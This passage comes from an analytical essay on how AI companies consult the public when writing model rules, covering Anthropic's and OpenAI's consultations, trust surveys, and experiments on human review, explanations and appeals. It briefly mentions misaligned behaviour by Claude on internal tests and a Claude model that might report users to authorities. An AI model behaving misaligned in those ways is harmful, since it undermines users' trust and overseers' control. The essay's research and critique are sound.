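### A constitution from public votes

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried to write a model's constitution from the public's suggestions. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how they recruited a sample that matched American adults by age, gender, income and region. They excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI because a trial without this filter had produced poor data.

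Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The organisers supplied 21 statements as examples, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Human moderators then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything off topic, which left 275 statements.

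The moderators also removed requests that the model could not carry out. For example, they rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. Two years later, Anthropic faced the backlash over a Claude model that might contact the authorities. So at least one participant had raised the invented company's question in 2023, and the organisers discarded it for a reason that soon went out of date. A company whose product changes this fast would have to consult people repeatedly.

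To choose among the remaining statements, software divided participants into two groups with different voting patterns and calculated a score for each statement:

consensus score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

A statement needed a score of about 0.72, which it would get if 85% of each group agreed. Suppose 95% of group A and 70% of group B support a statement, and group A has 80% of the participants. Overall support is 90%, but the score is 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.67, so the statement fails.

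This method protects the smaller group, and its result should be easy to accept because few people lose. But it does so by leaving out the questions that divide people. When those questions come up, the model must still respond, and its behaviour then depends on the rest of its training, which the company controls.

Anthropic's existing constitution also determined the length of the public one. The existing one contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 as well. They did this to reduce the risk of the training going wrong and to make the two texts comparable, but they acknowledge that there was no "true" reference point for the cut-off.

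Anthropic reported in 2023 that the two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and tended to describe good behaviour rather than forbid bad behaviour. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each text. The models performed equally well on language and maths, but the one trained on the public's principles showed less bias across nine social dimensions. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively instead of refusing to answer. The researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles.

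The model trained on the public's constitution was a research model. However, in its documentation for Claude 3, released in March 2024, Anthropic credits the project with one new principle, on respect for disability rights. This is a small change, but participants could point to it.

Meta chose discussion over voting for its 2023 forum on generative AI, which it held with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States questioned experts and talked in small groups on Stanford's automated platform. An earlier forum, on bullying in virtual reality, had more than 6,000 participants from 32 countries. Having a university analyse the results makes it harder for Meta to misreport what people said, but Meta kept control of the decisions.

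### How OpenAI compared people with its rules

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the study that came closest to changing a set of rules already in use. Participants had to be able to read English, and about a third lived in the United States. Each reviewed 5 to 20 invented requests to a chatbot on sensitive subjects, rather than the Model Spec itself. For each request, they ranked four possible replies, explained their ranking and wrote their own criteria for a good reply.

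OpenAI then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same replies according to the Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is hard to interpret. If it counts pairs of replies, random rankings would agree half the time. OpenAI chose the requests, and its models wrote the replies. The ranking model had also learned from human preference data, as OpenAI points out, so it might have agreed with people fairly often whatever the Spec contained. OpenAI could test this by having the same model rank the replies without the Spec.

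Liking a reply is also different from accepting the company's authority to set the rule behind it. Someone can like how ChatGPT answers a question about abortion and still think OpenAI has no right to decide how it should answer. The study measured something close to outcome favourability, which matters a great deal for acceptance, but OpenAI does not report asking people whether it had the right to decide.

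OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into new rules. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes, and kept those that made the ranking model agree more with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported those changes. The researcher inferred from one conversation that people would want the assistant to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this, but a researcher can't read the responses of a million people.

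### What OpenAI did with the proposals

OpenAI decided in an internal review to adopt some of the proposals, defer others to later work, and set others aside on principle or because they were not feasible. The reviewers considered risks that the study had not covered, such as whether a more permissive rule would allow mass manipulation. Participants had also judged replies containing erotica without having to weigh children's safety or emotional dependence on a chatbot.

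These are sensible reasons for caution, but political and sexual content were among the subjects on which participants disagreed with the Spec most. The public may therefore have had least influence where it most wanted something different. OpenAI also said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy. In the invented example, the clause on reporting crimes would have to rank high, because otherwise a suspect could tell the assistant to ignore it. Participants would therefore have a better chance of changing the assistant's tone than of changing that clause.

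OpenAI acknowledges that it did not check the study's final proposals with participants. It also concedes that a process with many automated parts "may not offer enough legitimacy" because people find such parts harder to interpret.

The company has since published the participants' criteria so that outsiders can study them. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) explains that language models filtered out unclear or irrelevant criteria, leaving around 15,000. Models, helped by human reviewers, then condensed these to a core list of at most four per request. One request was for the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Its full list includes a criterion that the reply should give the Islamic context and another that it should avoid religious commentary unless the user asks for it, but its core list contains neither.

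Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core often reflects the dominant views among participants. Publishing both lists lets anyone see what the short one leaves out. By contrast, respondents could not check how Canada's models had sorted their answers.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains who normally writes the rules. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, dozens of employees have contributed text, and a group from across the company approves the final version. The public can fill in feedback forms, publish criticism or take part in exercises such as collective alignment. OpenAI says public feedback has led to many changes but does not list them, so a user who complained about a rule can't tell whether the complaint had any effect.

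### 80,508 interviews and no clause

Anthropic's interviews were much larger in scale. Over one week, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to talk to Claude about their hopes and fears. Claude asked what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, whether AI had taken a step towards that, and how AI's development might go against their values. Claude then sorted the answers into categories.

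None of the published questions concerned a particular rule, but some of the answers were relevant to how Claude should behave. About 12% of people worried that AI was too restricted, for example by paternalistic filters, and another 11% that it was too agreeable and might encourage people's delusions. These comments would be useful to anyone revising Claude's constitution, especially because they partly conflict. An assistant that pushes back more will seem patronising to some of the people who already find it too restrictive.

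Anthropic has not set out how such comments could change the rules. Its notice about the December interviews says it will use the responses for research, to improve its models and services, and for publication. Its *Societal Impacts* page says the team turns its findings into changes to Claude's behaviour, but this is a general statement about the team's research. In its Public Benefit Report, Anthropic (2026) also quotes interviewees as evidence that people already benefit from AI, including a worker in Colombia who had time to cook with their mother.

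So the interviewees could express their views but could not see any connection between what they said and a decision. In the experiment by Fulay and colleagues, people in this position felt heard by the AI but were less convinced that their input had been valuable. But Anthropic never promised its interviewees a say in the rules, so they have less reason to feel cheated if the rules stay the same.

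### Who did Anthropic ask about the constitution?

Anthropic published Claude's new constitution on 21 January 2026, a few weeks after the interviews. Staff had been revising a draft since the autumn, so the interviews probably came too late to affect it much. In the acknowledgements, Anthropic names 16 outside commenters, including AI safety researchers, philosophers, legal scholars, a Catholic priest and a bishop. Several Claude models also gave feedback.

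Anthropic has made firmer commitments to consult Claude than to consult the public. In Claude's constitution, it commits to seeking Claude's feedback on major decisions that might affect the model, and says it would like more formal ways to learn what Claude thinks. In the post introducing the document, Anthropic says it will probably consult more experts about future versions, and hopes an outside community will arise to critique such texts. The post does not mention a public consultation.

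Consulting people about the document would also be hard. Anthropic wrote it mainly for Claude to read, and generally prefers judgement to fixed rules. An article in Lawfare counts at least fourteen competing values that Claude must weigh, such as privacy and the rule of law, in no particular order. People can vote on whether an assistant should report a crime, but it is much less clear how they would vote on the right balance among fourteen values, or how they would know afterwards whether the balance had changed. OpenAI, by contrast, says that its Model Spec is primarily for humans, and the Model Spec includes short examples that people could rank or dispute.

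According to the constitution, Anthropic aims for value judgements that "wide swaths of relevant stakeholders can feel reasonably comfortable with". That is a claim about perceived legitimacy, or something close to it, and a survey could test it. The commentator thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, begins with the more basic question of how and when Anthropic will amend the document.

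Anthropic has since widened the range of people it talks to. Its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes discussions with scholars, clergy and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Anthropic hopes these discussions might inform the constitution, and it plans to include legal scholars, psychologists, writers and civic institutions.

In one of these discussions, scholars of character formation talked about how a mentor can serve as an external conscience. This led researchers to give Claude a tool that returned a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude then showed markedly less misaligned behaviour on several internal tests, although the researchers don't yet know how much of this came from the reminder and how much from pausing to reflect.

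This is easier to trace than anything from the 80,508 interviews. A few experts who talked directly to researchers could see the effect of what they said, perhaps because someone in the room could act on it. Although an AI interviewer can listen to far more people, it can't decide to run an experiment based on what they say.

### Who trusts an AI company to decide?

For the first *Anthropic Public Record*, the polling firm YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Anthropic (2026) published the results, including how many people trusted different institutions to decide how AI is developed and used.

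| Institution | Share of Americans who trust it |
|---|---|
| Independent experts | 43% |
| Federal government | 20% |
| International bodies | 20% |
| State and local government | 19% |
| AI companies | 15% |

The 85% total includes people who skipped the question or didn't know, so it doesn't mean that 85% of Americans distrust AI companies. People might also trust a company to gather views without trusting it to make the decision. But Anthropic and OpenAI each did both in their consultations.

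The results also suggest that a company consulting only its users will miss many people who distrust it. The roughly 6% of Americans who use AI every day both at work and in their personal lives trusted every institution, including AI companies, more than the public did. Anthropic notes that its interviewees were active users who had already found Claude worth using. If the Irish experiment on citizens' assemblies is a guide, a company has most to gain from consulting people who distrust it, but an invitation inside its own app is a poor way to reach them.

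Among heavy users, 74% still thought the government should be involved in developing and regulating AI, compared with 71% of everyone surveyed, so trusting a company more does not seem to make people want it to govern itself.

### Why the company's own interviewer is a problem

A machine's reputation for neutrality is less reassuring when its owner has an interest in the result. The hypothetical company has trained its interviewer to follow the current rules, which could unintentionally bias the interview. When a participant says that the assistant should never report anybody, the interviewer might ask, "Even if a child is in danger?" When another participant wants more reporting, the interviewer might not ask about false accusations. Each conversation would seem fair, but over 1,000 of them the company would collect more doubts about the first position than the second.

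The same difficulty arises when AI analyses the answers. Users who complained about Claude did so to Claude, which then categorised their complaints. In OpenAI's automated method, one of its models represented the Spec, and a model also looked for disagreements and proposed changes. OpenAI acknowledges that the results can change with the choice of model. Even if neither company cheated, participants could wonder whether a different model would have produced a different result.

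The company's motives are another source of doubt. Anthropic acknowledges in its constitution that it has a commercial incentive that might affect which traits it brings out in Claude. Parisi (2025), in *Anthropic Interviewer Explores Claude Users’ Views About AI*, reports that Anthropic wanted feedback from its interviews partly to develop better products. There is nothing wrong with that, but participants can't easily tell whether they are taking part in market research or a consultation. The difference matters because people who think they have been consulted expect an answer, which a company doing market research doesn't owe them.

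If first impressions shape later judgments, as fairness heuristic theory holds, the way a consultation describes its host could matter a great deal. The instructions for the 2023 project said that "a team of AI researchers" was running it. If people take that to mean independent experts, they may start with far more trust than if they think of an AI company.

Publishing awkward results is some evidence of good faith. Anthropic reported that only 15% of people trust companies like it, and OpenAI listed the flaws in its own method. Participants may give the companies credit for this, although few people read a company's research pages.

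### Is it the AI or the company?

None of the studies above separates distrust of the host from distrust of AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch varied whether AI or humans ran a discussion, but not who organised it. The *Anthropic Public Record* asked about trust in institutions, but not about who or what should conduct their consultations. Canadians who objected to their government's consultation complained about the host and the AI together.

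An experiment could separate people's reaction to AI interviewers from their distrust of the company running the consultation. Four groups would read about the same consultation, but the interviewer would be either an AI or a human, and the host either an AI company or an independent body. If people rate the AI-run version as less legitimate by the same amount under both hosts, they are reacting to the technology. If the drop is larger under the company, some of it comes from distrust of the host, and an independent host could remove that part.

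The study would need only about 2,600 people, a twentieth of the number YouGov surveyed for Anthropic. That would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting an AI penalty that is 0.29 points larger under the company than under the independent body, assuming ratings vary as much as they did in the German survey.

Until someone runs it, estimates of how much acceptance a company loses by using AI may be too low. If distrust of the company doubled the fairness gap found in Germany, the invented company would lose the acceptance of about 23 of the 400 disappointed people by using AI, instead of 12. It would also lose some people's acceptance whether AI or its own employees conducted the interviews, because it would not be a neutral host in either case.

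### Is some public input better than none?

The companies' main argument is that they will have to write rules for their models anyway. A model must respond somehow when a user asks for erotica or mentions a crime, and without public input, employees alone would decide how. OpenAI says no single person or institution should define ideal behaviour for everybody, and Anthropic says AI companies alone should not determine the direction of AI. Drawing on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, Huang and colleagues add that people who disagree about principles may still be content with the results of a fair procedure.

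They can also point out that public input gave Claude a principle on disability rights, and that OpenAI's participants drew attention to indirect signs of suicidal intent. Both projects published their data, so critics can check the companies' conclusions, which an internal meeting would not have allowed.

One objection is that a company could use its consultations to argue that it doesn't need outside regulation. Americans seem to want more than consultation. When asked how to ensure that AI develops in humanity's interest, 47% put legal liability for AI companies among their top three choices, and 29% chose independent watchdogs with real power. Anthropic does not present its consultations as a substitute for regulation, and in the same article it mentions its proposal for mandatory independent testing and for government power to block dangerous systems.

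Asking for input can also be worse than not asking, if participants come to see the exercise as a sham. OpenAI reduced this risk by admitting that it had turned down some changes and explaining which kinds it was less likely to make. It would have reduced the risk further by giving that explanation before participants started.

No one yet knows whether these exercises have increased acceptance. Anthropic or OpenAI could find out cheaply by telling a random half of the people in a national survey about its consultation, then asking everyone whether the company has the right to set its model's rules. Because the survey would include people who never took part, it would show whether they give the company any credit for consulting others.

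A company's own consultation would measure only perceived legitimacy. Anthropic gives Claude three considerations for judging whether someone is using power legitimately: fair process, accountability and transparency. Publishing rules and data helps with transparency, though the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that transparency is not authorisation. Accountability is harder for a company to provide through a consultation it runs itself. Participants in these consultations could advise, rank and complain, but not overrule the company.

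## Which design features restore the sense of being heard?

Organisers can do little about public opinion of AI, but they can choose who has the final say, what reasons people receive and whether people can correct what an AI wrote about them. Some of these features give participants more influence over the rule, while others only make the process look better and could help an organiser win acceptance for a consultation that ignores its participants. Most of the experiments concern a decision about one person, such as a bail ruling or a loan, so applying their findings to a rule for millions of people takes some guesswork.

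### A human with the final say

In 2022 Chen and colleagues found that people thought robot judges were less fair than human ones. Their follow-up, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), studies a possible remedy in two experiments, in which 7,651 participants judged decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. Each decision came from a human, an algorithm, or a human who consulted the algorithm's recommendation but made the final decision. The experiments also varied whether the human judge reviewed the case thoroughly or briefly, according to the University of Hong Kong's 2026 announcement of a talk with the same title.

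Participants again rated the algorithm as less fair than the human. Giving a human the final say removed the gap, even when the review was brief.

The combined procedure closed the gap completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals, and Black participants thought it was less fair than White participants did. The Tinbergen Institute's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2025) summarises an earlier version with about 4,800 observations, in which the gap between human and robot courts was smaller among Black participants to begin with. Perhaps a human judge is less reassuring to people who expect human judges to be biased against them. In the experiment by Claudy and colleagues, most people chose the AI when they knew that the human's bias would hurt them. If the same is true of companies, users who distrust a company's staff will not find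 it very reassuring that an employee approved the AI's work.

If a brief review earns as much credit as a thorough one, an organiser that cares only about public perception has no reason to pay for the thorough one. Nominal oversight could then make a flawed procedure look legitimate, which Chen and colleagues call "human-washing". An employee of the invented company could approve 1,000 AI summaries in an afternoon without opening a transcript. The company could then truthfully announce that a human had the final say, although participants would have no more influence than before.

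People may notice weak oversight if the organiser describes it plainly. In *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) asked 1,598 people in the United States to rate ways of deciding where to send police, which pupils a school should admit and where refugees should live.

| Who decides | Perceived fairness (1–7) | Perceived accuracy (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| A human who always does their own analysis as well as using the algorithm's | 5.20 | 5.2 |
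| A human without an algorithm | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| A human who usually relies on the algorithm alone | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| The algorithm | 4.64 | 4.83 |

People preferred the human who always did their own analysis, partly because they expected that procedure to be more accurate. They rated the human who usually relied on the algorithm lower, which suggests that they care about scrutiny when they can see it is missing. They may still assume that a "brief review" involves real scrutiny.

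An organiser can show that its reviewers have real influence by publishing how often they change the AI's work, since a reviewer who approves 1,000 summaries without changing any is probably not reading them. The British government published this figure after testing its consultation tool in Scotland.

### Reasons that fit the person

In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) tested whether giving reasons makes an automated decision seem fairer. They showed 4,250 German adults official letters about a daycare place, a university application and an asylum seeker's request to move. The letters either had an official's signature or stated that the decision was fully automated.

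The letters also varied in the reasons they gave. In the daycare case, the authority told a mother that it had no place for her child. One version gave no reason, and another said only that the authority had followed the "applicable regulations". A third set out the general criteria. The two fullest versions also discussed her application. One said the centres she had chosen were full, and the other said she could have had a place if she had considered centres further away.

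| Reason in the letter | Gain in fairness over no reason, human decision | Gain in fairness over no reason, automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| The decision followed the regulations | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| The general criteria | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| What would have led to a different result | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| Why this application failed | +0.82 | +1.22 |

Individual reasons helped automated decisions the most, narrowing the gap between human and automated decisions from more than 0.47 points to about 0.2 on a seven-point scale. Without any reasons, the gap was about 0.58 points. Explaining why the application failed raised an automated letter's score by about 1.22 points, which put it about 0.64 points above a signed letter with no explanation (1.22 − 0.58).

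But the reference to regulations also raised ratings, although it contained no information about the decision. An organiser could get some of the benefit by thanking participants for their views and saying it had considered them all. Giving reasons increases people's influence only if they can use those reasons to object. In *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, Metikoš and Van Domselaar (2025) argue for a right to an explanation on the grounds that people need to contest decisions.

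The invented company can explain why the clause leaves out a person's proposal, although it cannot explain a personal refusal because it makes one rule for everybody. For example, if someone wanted the assistant to report fraud, the company could reply that the risk of false accusations was too high, and that it would reconsider if tests showed the assistant could recognise fraud reliably. The person could then check those reasons and argue with them.

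If each point of fairness adds 0.4 points of acceptance, as the Swedish and Irish experiments suggest, a gain of 1.22 points would win over at most about 49 of the 400 disappointed people. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the German ratings covered the fairness of the decision as well as the procedure, and an explanation of a person's own case is more personal than one of a general rule.

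### A right to contest the result

*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) reports a lending experiment separating three features that often come together. The 267 participants read that a bank's algorithm had refused a customer a loan. The researchers varied whether the bank explained the refusal, whether an employee checked cases in which the algorithm's prediction was uncertain, and whether the customer could contest the decision.

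In the lending experiment, explanations made the information that Kim received seem fairer, and a right to contest made the procedure seem fairer. Human oversight had no detectable effect on either, but the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. The researchers had planned their sample to detect differences of about half a standard deviation. In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment, a human who usually relied on the algorithm improved perceived fairness by only about 0.13 standard deviations. The lending result therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with the results for judges.

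Participants also rated, on a scale from −3 to +3, whether Kim had been able to express views (voice) and had influence over the outcome.

| Kim's options after the refusal | Voice | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.84 | −1.69 |
| Object and add information, with the same system deciding again | −0.81 | −1.21 |
| Ask a human who was not involved before to decide again | −0.65 | −1.30 |

The ratings improved but stayed below zero. People readily agreed that an appeal could correct mistakes, but still did not think Kim had much of a say. The job seekers in Wang and colleagues' experiment also valued appeals, whatever the system's error rate. An appeal therefore seems worth having, but it comes late, whereas a consultation can let people correct the AI's account of their views before anyone uses it.

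### Correcting your own record

After an interview, an AI can show the participant a summary and ask what it got wrong. Only the corrected version goes to the decision-maker. This gives participants more process control, because they influence what the decision-maker reads even if they have no vote.

It could also catch a known type of mistake. In Scotland, the software usually missed arguments that did not fit its list of themes, and the people who made those arguments would have been well placed to notice the omission.

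There is still no good estimate of how much more heard people feel when they can correct an AI's summary of their own views. The closest thing to a test comes from the Habermas Machine, whose users preferred statements revised to reflect their criticisms, but those statements were written for a group. In the experiment by Fulay and colleagues, interviewees could dispute the AI's prediction of their vote, but the researchers did not test what difference this made.

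Companies already sell tools for this. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026), a blog post by a consultation specialist, describes a Dutch product called Dembrane. People talk in small groups and record themselves on their phones. The software transcribes the conversations and finds themes while everyone is still in the room, so participants can challenge its interpretation. The company claims almost 3,000 projects and about 6,000 hours of recorded dialogue. These figures measure how much the tool is used, not whether participants feel more heard or have more influence. The post also points out that better software cannot make the people in the room more representative of everyone the decision affects.

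A participant can also approve an accurate summary of their views and still find none of them in the company's final report, for example if the report counts only the ten most common themes.

### Following a comment to the decision

In *Voice to Vision*, Hughes, Overney and colleagues (2025) built a website that lets people trace their comments through a real planning process. The site displays about 3,000 residents' comments on a plan for a neighbourhood of about 256,000 people in a large American city. Each comment has a label that links it to the goals and strategies that cite it. If none do, the label gives a reason, such as that the comment fell outside the project's scope. Visitors can also listen to recordings of the speakers for 14% of the comments.

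The researchers showed the site to 17 residents. Many liked seeing that others shared their concerns and how much work had gone into the plan, but they kept asking what the city would do. Feeling heard did not satisfy people who wanted safer streets or affordable housing. The study had no comparison group, and two planners who managed the process co-wrote it, so it cannot show how much the site improved trust.

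Few residents used the site on their own. The researchers' analysis of its first months, March to May 2025, covered 84 session IDs, which give only a rough count of visitors. The feedback page received one response. An organiser who wants people to know what happened to their comments should probably write to them instead of waiting for them to look it up.

Traceability can also mislead. Planners who have already made up their minds can search 3,000 comments for a few that agree with them, so citing a comment does not prove that it changed anything. One planner in the study resisted tying every recommendation to residents' comments because the real reasoning is messier.

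Comparing the draft with the final text is a better check. *Lost in Translation* (2025), a study of how governments consulted people about AI, describes how Colombia's government released its final AI roadmap six days after the consultation closed and said that comments had "improved" it. The study reports that the final text kept the draft's structure and content and did not highlight any changes. A marked-up copy would have let respondents judge the claim themselves.

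People can feel more heard when they can check a summary, even if checking it gives them no influence. Yan, Krupnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government*, tested a tool that summarises what residents say at city council meetings and links each claim to the original comment and a video of the speaker. After 72 residents of Ann Arbor and Seattle used it, the share who agreed that their voice is heard in local government rose from 28% to 46%, or by about 13 people.

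The councils had not changed how they treated comments, and participants were mostly reading what other people had said. Some may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find, because the study compared the same people before and after. Readers can also use links only to check what a summary includes, not what it leaves out.

*Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy* (2026) describes a dashboard that links each audience reaction to the moment in a debate when it occurred. This gives an organiser a more detailed record, but participants still need to learn what the organiser did with it.

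### Hearing from other participants

An interview with an AI is private, so people cannot tell whether others disagree with them for good reasons. In the experiment by Fulay and colleagues, showing participants other people's views increased their trust in the decision more than interviewing them did. Participants said they wanted to know who had voted for what and why a proposal had passed, and to be able to vote again.

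Recordings of people explaining their views may help more than statistics about support. *Agora* had 44 students write policies that many people could support. Some students saw only each draft's likely support, while others could also hear interviewees explain their reasons. Those who heard the reasons reported understanding other perspectives better. Hearing them may also change what people want and so influence the result.

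The largest test compared different ways of taking part in decisions about AI policy. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, asked 746 Americans to help divide budgets among priorities such as limits on government surveillance and personal ownership of data. Everyone tried three processes in random order:

- **Joining in:** the person discussed the budget with four AI agents that played other people.
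- **An AI representative:** an agent interviewed the person and then argued for their views in the discussion.
- **A single AI:** one model interviewed the person and wrote the budget by itself, with no discussion.

Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for joining in, 6.9 for the representative and 6.1 for the single AI, the cheapest design for an organiser, in which an AI interviews people and then writes the rule. People also thought the first two processes were fairer than the single AI, by 0.30 and 0.25 standard deviations. Both gains are slightly larger than the 0.22 penalty the AI label produced in the German survey.

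No participant talked to another human, so the experiment shows the value of having a discussion but not of meeting people who disagree. Participants were evenly split when asked to compare an AI representative with a discussion among humans.

Satisfaction and fair influence can also conflict when AI agents represent people. One participant felt that their agent had been "steamrolled", and people with more assertive agents liked being represented more. But in 5,947 simulated discussions, agents pulled the budget further towards their own side when instructed to write longer messages or cooperate less. An organiser who lets participants make their agents assertive could therefore please them but give most of the influence to those who are good at writing instructions. About 80% of participants were moderately or extremely worried about this kind of manipulation.

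### Choosing a human or an AI

Letting participants choose between a human and an AI interviewer would spare those who dislike talking to a machine. It could also affect the result, because some people who avoid AI-run discussions out of worry about AI might take part if they could talk to a person.

There is little evidence on whether letting people choose how they are consulted affects acceptance. Job seekers valued being able to opt for a human from the start, and participants in Wenger and colleagues' experiments chose a human about six times in ten. Wuttke and colleagues' interviewees liked speaking to the AI more when they had chosen to speak, but people who choose to speak may already be more comfortable doing so.

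The choice between a human and an AI interviewer must not affect how much a person's views count. If human interviewers write short notes while the AI produces full transcripts, people who choose a human will have less influence without knowing it. The company could avoid this by recording both types of interview, with permission, and analysing them in the same way.

### Promising something in advance

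Before a consultation starts, an organiser can promise to respond to the recommendations or to adopt them. An organiser that only promises to respond can still reject all of them, as long as it gives reasons. A promise to adopt them is the only feature that gives participants some decision control.

Adoption seems to matter more, because in the Irish experiment a citizens' assembly clearly increased acceptance among losers only when its advice prevailed. For the invented company, the gain would be at most about 35 of the 400 disappointed people if it followed the advice, and about 8 if it did not. The experiment did not test the promise itself, which might add to the benefit by showing that the organiser is taking a risk, or might raise hopes and make a later refusal more frustrating.

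A company could promise to adopt the wording that most participants support, unless that would break the law or fail a safety test published beforehand. It needs these exceptions because it cannot sensibly promise to adopt anything that people might propose. It should also set a deadline for its response. *Lost in Translation* reports that Australia's government consulted people about AI from June to August 2023 and published an interim response in January 2024. Participants may assume that nobody listened if they hear nothing for five months and don't know when to expect an answer.

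### How good is the evidence for each feature?

The table ranks the features by the strength of the experimental evidence that they improve perceived fairness or acceptance. Researchers have barely tested some features, so one near the bottom may still work well.

| Feature | Best evidence | Where researchers tested it | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Individual reasons | 4,250 people in Henning and Langenbach's experiment, with similar results elsewhere | Administration, courts, lending and hiring | Impressions, unless people can use the reasons to object |
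| 2. A human with the final say | 7,651 people in the newer experiments by Chen and colleagues, but no clear effect in lending | Courts, administration, lending and hiring | Impressions, unless the human changes the AI's work |
| 3. Adopting participants' advice | 1,309 Irish adults, but no test of a promise | An invented consultation | Influence |
| 4. A right to appeal | 1,919 job seekers and 267 people judging a loan refusal | Hiring and lending | Influence, if appeals can succeed |
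| 5. Discussion and contact with other views | 746 people in the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, and 181 in that by Fulay and colleagues | Simulated consultations | Both, since people may change their minds |
| 6. Tracing comments | 72 people in the study by Yan and colleagues, and 17 in that by Hughes and colleagues, with no comparison groups | Council meetings and a real neighbourhood plan | Mostly impressions |
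| 7. Correcting one's own record | Only indirect evidence, from 245 people who criticised group statements | An experiment on writing group statements | Influence over what the decision-maker reads |
| 8. A choice of human or AI | Only indirect evidence, mainly from job seekers | Hiring | Influence, if it brings in people who would stay away |

The two features with the strongest evidence have hardly any evidence from consultations. They are also the easiest to fake.

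### The clause on reporting crimes, step by step

The invented company could use all eight features when it consults 1,000 people about whether its assistant should report suspected crimes. The costs below are based on assumed rates of $20 an hour for participants, which is what Hughes and colleagues paid residents in their workshops, and $75 an hour for staff and outside reviewers. The other quantities are guesses unless a source is given. The example follows one imaginary participant, who wants the assistant to report fraud against elderly people.

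1. **Make the promise.** The company publishes its draft clause and lists anything it will not change. It promises to adopt the wording that most participants support, subject to its legal and safety conditions, and to respond within 60 days. Writing and checking this takes 20 hours of staff time, or $1,500. The larger cost is that the company may have to adopt a clause it dislikes.
2. **Offer a choice of interviewer.** The participant chooses the AI because she finds it easier to tell a machine about a relative who was convicted of fraud. If 600 people choose a human, as Wenger and colleagues' results suggest, their 15-minute interviews take 150 hours and cost $11,250.
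3. **Let people correct the record.** The AI's summary says that the participant wants "more reporting of crime". She changes this to fraud against elderly people, and adds that she opposes reporting drug use. Five minutes each for 1,000 people costs about $1,700. If 200 people dispute something that needs a human decision, at three minutes each, that adds $750.
4. **Let people hear each other.** Before the discussion at her table, the participant listens to someone whose bank froze their account after a false fraud alert. Ten minutes of listening for everyone costs about $3,300. The company needs permission to use the recordings, and should disguise the voices of people who describe crimes.
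5. **Give a human real authority.** A reviewer from outside the company reads 100 randomly chosen transcripts and compares them with the AI's summaries and the draft clause. At 15 minutes each, this costs about $1,900. The reviewer can send the clause back, and publishes every change.
6. **Explain the result to each person.** The company publishes the old and new wording side by side. It also writes to the participant to say that 140 people wanted the assistant to report fraud, why the clause does not include it, and what evidence would change that. An AI drafts the letters, and staff spend two minutes checking each one, at a cost of $2,500.
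7. **Hear appeals.** Anyone can argue within 30 days that the company misreported their views or broke its promise. If 50 people do so and each case takes an outside reviewer half an hour, this costs about $1,900.

The total is about $25,000, or $25 per participant, on top of the cost of the AI-run consultation. Almost half of the $25,000 pays for human interviewers. For a consultation as large as Anthropic's, with 80,508 interviews, human interviewers alone would cost about $900,000 if the same share of participants chose them.

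A company that cannot afford this could offer human interviews only to people who say they would otherwise stay away. It should be more reluctant to cut the outside review, because without it nobody outside the company can tell whether the summaries and letters are accurate. The promise costs the least money, but companies are most likely to resist it because it is the only step that could force them to adopt a clause they would not have written.

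## If people accept the rules, are the rules legitimate?

The invented company could skip the promise and the outside review, keep the interviews and the personal letters, and probably still win some people over. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 then say the company has the right to set the clause. Their answers measure perceived legitimacy. They may also count towards normative legitimacy, depending on why people gave them and whether people's acceptance can give a company authority at all.

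### The empty courtroom

A colleague of MacCoun once watched a group of lawyers settle an injury claim with no clients present. The plaintiff's lawyer worried that the client would refuse the deal because she wanted a hearing. So the judge dressed as if for a trial, brought her into a courtroom with no spectators and let her give her account from the witness stand. Afterwards she agreed to the settlement.

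The settlement may have been good. But the lawyers had finished negotiating it before she spoke, and she might have agreed to a worse one after the same performance.

Critics of procedural justice have long worried that authorities can use fair-seeming procedures to pacify people who have no power. In 1985 Ronald Cohen argued that employers, whose interests conflict with those of their staff, may offer limited participation to win loyalty. The sociologist Erving Goffman had described something similar in 1952. Con artists "cool the mark out", or help the victim accept the loss and go home quietly, and Goffman thought shops' complaint departments did much the same. MacCoun adds that an insurance executive once asked how to make meetings with clients more formal, so that fewer would contest their claims.

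The pacification objection has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Respectful treatment and a chance to speak make people more willing to accept a decision, even if they cannot influence it.
2. Treating people well costs an authority less than giving them influence.
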